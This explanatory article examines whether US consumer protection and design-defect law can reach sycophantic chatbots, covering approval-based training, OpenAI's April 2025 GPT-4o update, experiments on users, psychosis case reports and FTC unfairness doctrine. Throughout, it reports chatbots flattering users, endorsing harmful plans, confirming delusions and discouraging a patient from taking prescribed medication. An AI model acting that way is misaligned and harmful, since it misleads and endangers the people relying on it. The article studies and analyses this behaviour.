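# Can consumer protection and design-defect law reach sycophantic AI behavior?

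## What is AI sycophancy, and which laws could apply to it?

AI sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the user's own interests warrant. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write plausible replies. Families, and later state attorneys general, have sued chatbot makers, alleging that the software told troubled people what they wanted to hear. American law has no established claim for sycophancy, so the plaintiffs rely mainly on statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices and on the law of defective products.

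AI sycophancy covers several behaviors. One is giving in on facts. A chatbot correctly tells a user that antibiotics do not cure a cold, but when he replies that he is fairly sure they do, it apologizes and agrees. Another is praising poor work, as when a chatbot says a restaurant's business plan is ready for investors even though the plan leaves out the rent. A chatbot can also endorse a harmful plan. When a woman who takes a blood thinner says she feels fine and wants to stop, it replies that she knows her own body best. Finally, a chatbot can confirm a delusion. When a man writes that his neighbor's porch light is blinking messages at him, it answers that the pattern does look too regular for chance and offers to help decode it.

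The lawsuits mostly concern behavior like the last two, which can be called excessive validation. This means affirming a user's beliefs, feelings or plans when a careful adviser would question them. A chatbot can do this without literally agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong. A chatbot that assures her she did the right thing is flattering her, even though it contradicts what she said.

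Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, which is output with no basis in fact. A sycophantic answer is pulled toward pleasing the user, but it may still be accurate, as *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out. Not every user objects to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), which draws on Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, describes a startup founder who gave ChatGPT deliberately weak ideas and got approval for every one, but also people coping with trauma or isolation who sought out the affirmation and valued it.

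### How training on approval produces it

After a language model's initial training, companies turn it into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people would pick. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. If the raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model will score those answers higher, and training will make the chatbot more agreeable.

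*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. Users seem to like sycophantic answers too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated them about 9 percent higher in quality.

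*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn even a slight preference of this kind among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. In the standard model, the gap in reward between two answers reflects how often raters pick one over the other. Optimization then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(β × gap), where β measures how strongly training favors higher reward. As a hypothetical example, suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55 times in 100, a gap of about 0.2, and the chatbot agreed with a false claim 20 percent of the time before this training. It would then agree 23 percent of the time at β = 1, 41 percent at β = 5, and 65 percent at β = 10.

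This happens only where agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones, and often they do not. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user had pushed a wrong answer, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

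In work from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) graded three preference datasets. The preferred answer was more validating than its rival only slightly more often than it was less validating, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference came from cases where the user was right and deserved agreement. For mistaken moral claims, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. A general liking for flattery is therefore too crude an explanation.

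The Meta researchers found that grading rules and user profiles can also make a model more sycophantic. Companies can have an AI model grade replies under written rules. When the researchers had a model write rules for "social harmony," those rules rewarded replies that avoided corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Training a small model on 20 sets of such rules produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on their opposites. Giving a chatbot a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging 7 points and appearing in all 14 models tested. These were controlled tests on synthetic users, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to ordinary use. But companies choose their raters, grading rules and memory features, which is why plaintiffs can argue that these are part of a product's design.

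### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known episode of AI sycophancy involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives OpenAI's own early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

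OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the sycophantic version. Automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, as one might expect with a sycophantic model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off," but they had not been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for it either, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behavior. OpenAI released the version on the strength of the test and trial results despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call."

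On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Plaintiffs can cite that return as evidence of a safer design. The first public account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

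Current models still show the behavior. In September 2026, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a favorable answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49.2 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst at 64.4 percent. The researchers designed these conversations to provoke failure, so the figures are not everyday rates. Anthropic's own figures come closer to everyday rates. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

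Instructions can reduce sycophancy, but they can also make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophancy fell to 3.1 percent, but in a separate set of conversations its cold or dismissive replies rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. A prompt that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2 percent and produced no cold replies in that separate set, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

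### The legal map

Suppose the woman with the blood thinner stops taking it and has a stroke. Her state's attorney general could sue the chatbot's maker under a consumer protection statute. Every state has one, and many resemble the federal law that lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A deceptive practice is a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, such as an advertisement that presented the chatbot as a dependable source of medical advice. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Some states use broader tests.

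The attorney general sues on behalf of the public and can collect civil penalties without proving that the woman lost money. Courts impose those penalties for each violation, so even modest ones can add up to a very large total when a product has millions of users. The state can also seek refunds and a court order requiring the company to change its conduct. Consumers can often sue under the same statutes, but many states require them to show a loss of money or property, which fits a claim over a worthless subscription better than a claim over a stroke.

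The woman herself would more likely turn to tort law, which compensates people for injuries. Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective when it reached her, and that the defect caused her stroke. She would not have to prove carelessness. She would mainly allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's plan that affects every unit, rather than an error in making one of them. She might also allege that the company failed to warn her.

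A negligence claim focuses instead on the company's conduct. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable company would, and that this caused the harm. Negligence can apply to services as well as products, so plaintiffs commonly plead it alongside strict liability in case a court decides that software isn't a product. Either claim can lead to compensation for medical bills, lost earnings and pain, and to punitive damages if the company behaved badly enough. If she had died, her family or estate could sue.

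Nearly all of this is state law. The United States has no general federal tort law. Judges in each state have developed their own, legislatures have added to it, and federal courts apply the relevant state's law when they hear such cases. If the California Supreme Court decides that a chatbot is a product, that settles the question in California. Lawyers in Ohio can cite the decision, but courts there don't have to follow it. Federal law mostly provides defenses. A company may invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It may also invoke the First Amendment or argue that federal policy displaces the state's rule.

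What a court decision establishes depends on the stage of the case. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and the judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. This is called a ruling on the pleadings. If the company loses, the case can continue, but nobody has yet found that its chatbot was defective or hurt anyone. The plaintiff can then use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to demand internal documents about training and testing. If the company wins, the case may be over, although judges often let the plaintiff try again, and the plaintiff can appeal.

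If the case goes forward, the judge may later consider whether the evidence leaves a real dispute for a jury. A jury's verdict decides what happened, but only for the parties in that case. Settlements don't resolve legal questions, and companies commonly settle without admitting fault. A published holding from an appeals court generally binds the lower courts in its territory. Most of the chatbot cases are still at an early stage.

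Judges and legislators developed these claims with ladders, drugs and false advertisements in mind. An engineer can examine a broken ladder rung, but a sycophantic chatbot's alleged defect is in what it says, and the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. For example, "you know your own body best" is decent advice about when to go to bed, but it can be dangerous for someone deciding whether to stop taking a prescribed medication.

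For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent called sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviors qualify. On a scale from −3 to 3, unwarranted praise scored 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21. A California bill, SB 1119, defined "excessively sycophantic" conduct as conduct likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice." The bill did not list specific behaviors, so it left open which replies have that effect.

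Plaintiffs can argue that the defect is in the reward signals and grading rules that made sycophantic replies likely, not in any single reply. The company can respond that those choices affect users only through what the model says, so a court that orders a different design is ordering the company to say different things.

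## What harm does excessive validation do, and what must be proved in court?

Showing that a company's training choices made a chatbot sycophantic does not show that the sycophancy hurt anyone. Researchers have looked for harm mainly in experiments on volunteers with ordinary problems. The most serious lawsuits concern suicides, killings and psychotic episodes. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce these in a study, so the evidence is mostly patients' records and chat logs.

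### Experiments on ordinary users

Cheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 questions and statements about personal conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is at fault in a quarrel. The voters had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. Strangers online may judge more harshly than a friend would, but the finding held when paid online workers judged instead.

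The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants, filing their predictions and methods before collecting data. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25 percent higher than the other group. They were also half a point, or 10 percent, less willing to apologize or make amends. The imagined quarrels produced larger effects, up to 62 percent for feeling in the right and 28 percent for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read criticism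 apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

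A defense lawyer would point out that the other chatbot in these experiments was critical, not neutral. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people contrite rather than sycophancy making them stubborn. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. It compared three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, stayed impartial or challenged them. The 1,364 participants either talked with one version every other day for three weeks, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, or were in a control group that used no chatbot.

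The harm they found was small. People who used the sycophantic version later rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version. That gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, and researchers conventionally call a gap of that size small. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, and they did not differ significantly from the neutral group in intellectual humility, in how understood they felt by others or in how they ranked themselves against the average person. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make users blame the other party to a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. That test measured blame rather than users'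 sense of being right, so it doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that their figures overstate the effect of sycophancy compared with a neutral reply.

Results on opinions are mixed. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, short political conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from strictly accurate to extremely sycophantic. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with the chatbot's feedback, and the version made no significant difference to the quality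 of the emails. With only about 50 people in each group, these two studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

When sycophancy distorts beliefs, the choice of evidence may matter more than the praise. In the political experiments, one-sided facts made people more certain, while validation increased only their enjoyment. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found something similar with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and a chatbot then supplied more examples. The rule was "three even numbers," but a player might guess "numbers rising by two," and 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess without testing it. Among players who saw random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent of those using ordinary GPT-5.1. With a version instructed to praise players but given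 no instructions about which examples to choose, 11.8 percent found it, slightly more than with the ordinary version.

People often like sycophantic chatbots even when they can compare them with others. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. This appeal may have a limit. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, but rated the extremely sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model.

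A company might prefer to warn users instead of changing the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings with 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot a little less and were less inclined to return to it, but they were about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit. In a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff normally has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, so a company could cite this experiment to argue that no label would have helped. The plaintiff could reply that a warned user might have stopped using the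 chatbot, or that the company should have fixed the product.

### How agreement can become delusion

None of these experiments produced a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how one could arise. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs on new evidence exactly as the rules of probability require. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot reports evidence impartially.

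Suppose she wonders whether a safe vaccine is dangerous, and starts at 50 percent. In each round, she tells the chatbot what she thinks, it passes on one of two news items, and she updates her belief. Each of the two items has a 3 in 5 chance of being reassuring and a 2 in 5 chance of being alarming. If the vaccine were dangerous, those chances would be reversed, so an alarming item multiplies her odds that it is dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a reassuring item divides them by 1.5. One alarming item takes her from 50 to 60 percent, a second to 69 and a third to 77. When she has heard 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones, she is over 99 percent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

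An impartial chatbot picks one of two items at random, so it passes on an alarming one 40 percent of the time whatever the user says, and she will almost certainly learn the truth. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies picks an item that suits her whenever it can. When she voices worry, she hears alarming news unless both items are reassuring, so 64 percent of the time. When she voices confidence, she hears alarming news only if both items are alarming, which happens 16 percent of the time. In the model, her chance of voicing worry equals the probability she gives to the worrying view. At 50 percent, she hears alarming news 40 percent of the time, as she would from the impartial chatbot. But once that probability passes about 71 percent, the next item is more likely than not to be alarming, and on average each exchange takes her further from the truth. Three alarming items in a row at the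 start are enough to push her past 71 percent.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. When the chatbot could invent evidence and was sycophantic in every reply, half the simulated users ended in a catastrophic spiral. Spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer, as did making the user aware that it might be sycophantic, but even both measures together did not eliminate them.

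The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and never consults a doctor, so the simulation cannot predict how often real people spiral. In a lawsuit, the simulation would mainly help rebut the argument that only a foolish or sick person could be misled.

### Patients and population counts

Psychiatrists have published a few detailed cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept a total of about five hours over six nights while talking at length with ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study it. The chatbot gave him some sound advice, including to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it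 also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." After emergency doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, the chatbot discouraged him from taking it, and he refused the drug, citing advice from a chatbot. Although Shah and Morrin had the transcript, they call any contribution by the chatbot to his illness speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause.

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions of grandeur and total insomnia. Over the previous three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, earlier symptoms of depression, pressure at school and probably a viral infection, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her doctors eventually diagnosed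 bipolar disorder. Aquilina considers chatbots a risk in combination with such factors, but not a sufficient cause.

Larger searches have the same weakness. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, found several whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions and possibly mania, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that 181 patient notes mentioned chatbots and that symptoms seemed to worsen in dozens of patients. Clinicians are more likely to note a patient's chatbot use when it looks harmful, so researchers can't tell from these records how many patients used chatbots without trouble or with some benefit. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or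 worsen psychosis.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, a figure Shah and Morrin cite. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, which would be about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3 percent of people worldwide, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. Automated detection of rare conditions is also unreliable. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would come to 0.05 percent of users.

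The estimates are better evidence of what OpenAI knew. A negligence plaintiff must show that the company could have foreseen the danger, and after October 2025 OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that many people in crisis used its product.

### General and specific causation

In suits over drugs and chemicals, courts consider both whether the product can cause this kind of injury (general causation) and whether it caused this plaintiff's injury (specific causation). The plaintiff usually needs expert testimony on both. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires federal judges to exclude expert opinions that are not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and many state courts apply similar rules. Judges have often rejected opinions based only on case reports, because case reports have no comparison group.

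Some courts have looked for studies in which exposure more than doubles the risk. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people who don't use chatbots develop psychosis in a year, compared with 25 in 100,000 otherwise similar heavy users. Then 15 of those 25 cases would not have occurred without the heavy use, so any one heavy user's illness is more likely than not to be among them. None of the research described above provides such a figure for sycophantic chatbots.

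Chatbot plaintiffs can use chat logs to show what the chatbot said and how the user answered, whereas plaintiffs in chemical cases have no such record of how a toxin acted in a particular body years ago. A court doesn't need population studies to decide whether a doctor's bad advice led a patient to stop a drug, and it might treat a chatbot's advice the same way. That approach fits the earlier example of the woman with the blood thinner, since medical experts can readily explain how stopping the drug led to her stroke. It fits less well when the alleged injury is the psychosis itself, because a transcript can show that delusions grew during a conversation, but not that they wouldn't have grown anyway.

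### But-for cause and substantial factor

In most cases the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. In a design-defect case, the wrong is the product's defect, not its existence. The woman must therefore compare what happened with what she would have done if the chatbot had been less sycophantic. The defect caused her injury if a less sycophantic chatbot would have told her about the risk of stroke and she would have called her doctor, but not if she had already thrown the pills away. For the same reason, an experiment that uses a neutral chatbot as the comparison is better evidence than one that uses a critical chatbot, unless the plaintiff argues that a safe design would have challenged her.

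California juries decide whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause or the main one. This helps plaintiffs whose troubles have several sources, but they must ordinarily still show that the harm would not have happened without the wrong. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court explained that the substantial-factor test ordinarily includes this but-for test. The main exception is for independent causes that would each have been enough alone, as when two separate fires merge and burn down a house.

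### Suicide and crimes by others

Even when a wrong contributed to a death, a court may hold that someone's later act was a superseding cause, which means the original wrongdoer is not liable for the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they saw it as the free choice of the person who died.

The rule has exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant could be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A plaintiff whose relative became delusional during months of conversation might fit that exception, but would have to prove that the chatbot caused the illness. Another exception covers defendants with a special duty to protect the person, such as psychiatric hospitals and jails. The California Supreme Court declined to extend such a duty to pastors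 in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a suit by the parents of a young man who killed himself after receiving counseling at his church. A chatbot company could argue that it has even less of a duty than a pastor. But *Nally* concerned counselors who failed to prevent a suicide, and a plaintiff whose chat log contains encouragement is alleging more than a failure to act.

Many courts now ask more broadly whether the harm came from the very risk that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. If excessive validation is dangerous partly because a chatbot may affirm a suicidal user's plan, the company should have guarded against suicide, and it would make little sense for a user's suicide to release the company from liability.

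Similar reasoning applies when the user harms someone else. A deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had reason to expect it. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students shot by a schoolmate sued makers of video games, films and websites. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, finding the shooter's reaction to the material too unusual to foresee and treating the shooting as a superseding cause. Plaintiffs can point to *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to its broadcasts.

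A chatbot company may have had more warning than either defendant. Game makers sell the same game to everyone, but a chatbot generates each reply after the user has described his own situation. Suppose the man who saw messages in his neighbor's porch light had written that he meant to stop the neighbor, and the chatbot had praised his courage before he attacked. The company would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. That argument would be much stronger if he had never expressed hostility toward the neighbor.

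### When the user was already in crisis

Companies will probably argue that the user was in crisis before the conversations began. OpenAI did so in its November 2025 answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. If the same death would have happened at about the same time without the sycophantic replies, the argument is strong, because the plaintiff cannot prove but-for causation.

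Arguing only that the user was unusually fragile is a much weaker defense. Under an old rule of tort law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds him. Someone who carelessly bumps a man with a thin skull must pay for the fracture, even if an ordinary man would only have been bruised. A company that is otherwise liable can't avoid liability by showing that a healthier user would not have been harmed by the chatbot's replies, though it would owe compensation only for what it made worse, not for the illness the user already had. If the user had told the chatbot about the crisis, the harm would be easier to foresee.

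The chances of the patient whom Shah and Morrin describe would depend heavily on which injury he claimed. He would probably lose a claim that ChatGPT caused his mania, since his own doctors blame the drugs. He would have a better claim that it delayed his treatment, because he refused olanzapine in the emergency department and gave a chatbot's advice as a reason. OpenAI could respond that he accepted olanzapine soon afterwards, once doctors had admitted him to a psychiatric unit. He also refused it again later, while his care plan restricted his use of chatbots, which suggests that he had reasons of his own. His recovery doesn't show what part ChatGPT played, because he stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time.

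### Small harms to many users and grave harms to a few

A drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction with one's social life would not support a tort claim. Courts generally limit recovery for emotional harm without physical injury, and no individual could prove that a chatbot, rather than something else in their life, caused such a small change. The same effect could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. Consumer protection statutes suit this kind of harm better, because a state can collect civil penalties without proving individual losses, and a small injury to many people can count as substantial. Averages from experiments are therefore useful evidence for a state, though it would have to explain why many users prefer the product that allegedly harms them.

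A family can sue over one death whatever happens to the average user, but experiments of the usual size provide almost no evidence about deaths or psychotic episodes. Suppose sycophancy caused a grave episode in one user out of 10,000. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group of their three-week trial, so they would most likely have seen no such episode. The same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 episodes.

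Only the companies have enough data to look for effects that rare. A plaintiff could use discovery to ask how often signs of crisis appeared in conversations before, during and after the few days in April 2025 when the sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use. An increase would be some evidence of general causation. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence against it, because such harm may take longer to develop. The girl in Aquilina's report had been talking to her chatbot for three months.

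## Can excessive validation be an unfair practice?

A company can commit an unfair practice without misleading anyone. If a chatbot opened every conversation with a notice that it tends to flatter, a state would struggle to call the flattery deceptive. The state could still argue that the design is unfair because it injures people who have no good way to protect themselves.

Congress wrote the federal test for unfairness into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show three elements: substantial injury, no reasonable way for consumers to avoid it, and no benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh it. The FTC may use established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main ground.

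The test is demanding because Congress thought the FTC had gone too far. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post's editorial board warned of a "great national nanny" and that Congress curbed the agency. During that dispute, the FTC (1980) sent two senators a statement explaining how it understood unfairness, and the 1994 law largely follows it.

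### Substantial injury

Under the FTC's 1980 statement, a substantial injury usually means a loss of money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. "Trivial or merely speculative" harm does not qualify, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either. Under a footnote, emotional harm could qualify in an extreme case with clear, tangible injury. The footnote cites the ban on harassing late-night calls from debt collectors as a comparison.

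A user who refuses a prescribed drug or puts his savings into a hopeless business has suffered the kind of injury the test covers. It is less clear whether the test covers the average effects found in experiments. Feeling slightly less satisfied with one's social life is a subjective harm, and when a user becomes less willing to apologize, much of the harm falls on the person owed the apology.

A state could cite another footnote in the statement, which says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. But in the best-known example, *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), the harm was financial. A pest-control company had raised the annual fees of about 207,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed price. Each customer paid only a little more, but the company collected over $7 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding of unfairness. A court can add up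 dollars more easily than points on a satisfaction scale, so a state relying on averages would have to connect them to losses that a court recognizes.

Rare but grave injuries may fit the unfairness standard more easily. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered gasoline tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver loosened the cap. Over some 40 years, the spray had burned at least 12 people, one fatally, among the users of about 1.3 million tractors. The Commission rejected a deception charge because accidents were so rare, but it found the company's failure to warn owners unfair. By the same reasoning, a state would not have to show that chatbots harm the typical user, though it would still have to show that validation caused the deaths or illnesses it cited. That would be harder than in the tractor case, because the cause of a psychotic episode is much less obvious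 than the cause of a burn.

The FTC has occasionally treated psychological harm from software as part of an unfairness case. In a 2022 complaint against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, it alleged that switching on live voice and text chat by default was unfair to children and teenagers, whom strangers then bullied and threatened. Epic settled, so no court decided whether the injury was substantial.

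### Whether users could avoid it

In *Orkin*, the court explained that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they know how to limit the damage afterwards. Chatbot users have plenty of means, such as closing the app, asking a friend, or choosing a different personality in ChatGPT's settings. A single instruction removed most of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. A company could cite that result as evidence that users can easily protect themselves, but a state could respond that the company could easily have protected them.

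It is less clear that users have reason to expect an injury. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare unlabeled versions of a chatbot, nearly half chose one that did not flatter them. Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, an opinion piece about the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, therefore goes too far in asserting that users could not tell flattery from ordinary advice. But most users never see two versions side by side.

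The tractor case suggests that a company may not be able to defend itself by arguing that, after years of news coverage, everyone knows chatbots are agreeable. Farmers knew they shouldn't open a hot fuel tank, but the Commission found that they did not understand how much depended on that precaution. Similarly, a user may know that chatbots flatter people without suspecting that the reply he is reading is flattery. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, even a warning banner left users just as convinced that they were right.

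The company has a better argument when users prefer the flattery. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it does not bring unfairness cases "to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions." It brings them when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice, for instance by withholding information, coercing consumers, or unduly influencing highly susceptible people. An adult who enjoys hearing that he was right about a quarrel faces no such obstacle. For children and people in a mental health crisis, the state could point to the FTC's example of undue influence, in which sellers promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. But those sellers lied, and the FTC said it would use this theory only against conduct that resembled coercion and did significant harm.

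### Benefits, and what to compare them with

The balance depends heavily on how a court defines the practice. If the practice is offering a chatbot to the public, the benefits are very large, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to study, write and solve problems. A state would define it more narrowly, perhaps as training a model on user approval without testing it for sycophancy. Under that definition, the court should count only the benefits that would be lost if the practice ended.

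The FTC's commissioners had this disagreement in 2014, when Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made inside apps. After a parent typed a password, Apple allowed more purchases for 15 minutes without telling the parent. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that only a tiny fraction of customers had suffered unwanted charges and that the agency should have weighed their losses against the convenience of a smooth system for everyone else. A chatbot maker would prefer his approach to that of the majority, which focused on Apple's failure to tell parents about the 15 minutes, an omission that had little benefit for anyone.

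Even under the narrower definition, validation has some value. Some people coping with trauma or isolation seek it, and a chatbot that questioned every plan would be tiresome. Engagement is a weaker argument for the company, because the statute counts benefits to consumers or to competition, and the company gains most directly from longer sessions. Time spent with a product is some evidence that people enjoy it, but weaker evidence when the product may be habit-forming.

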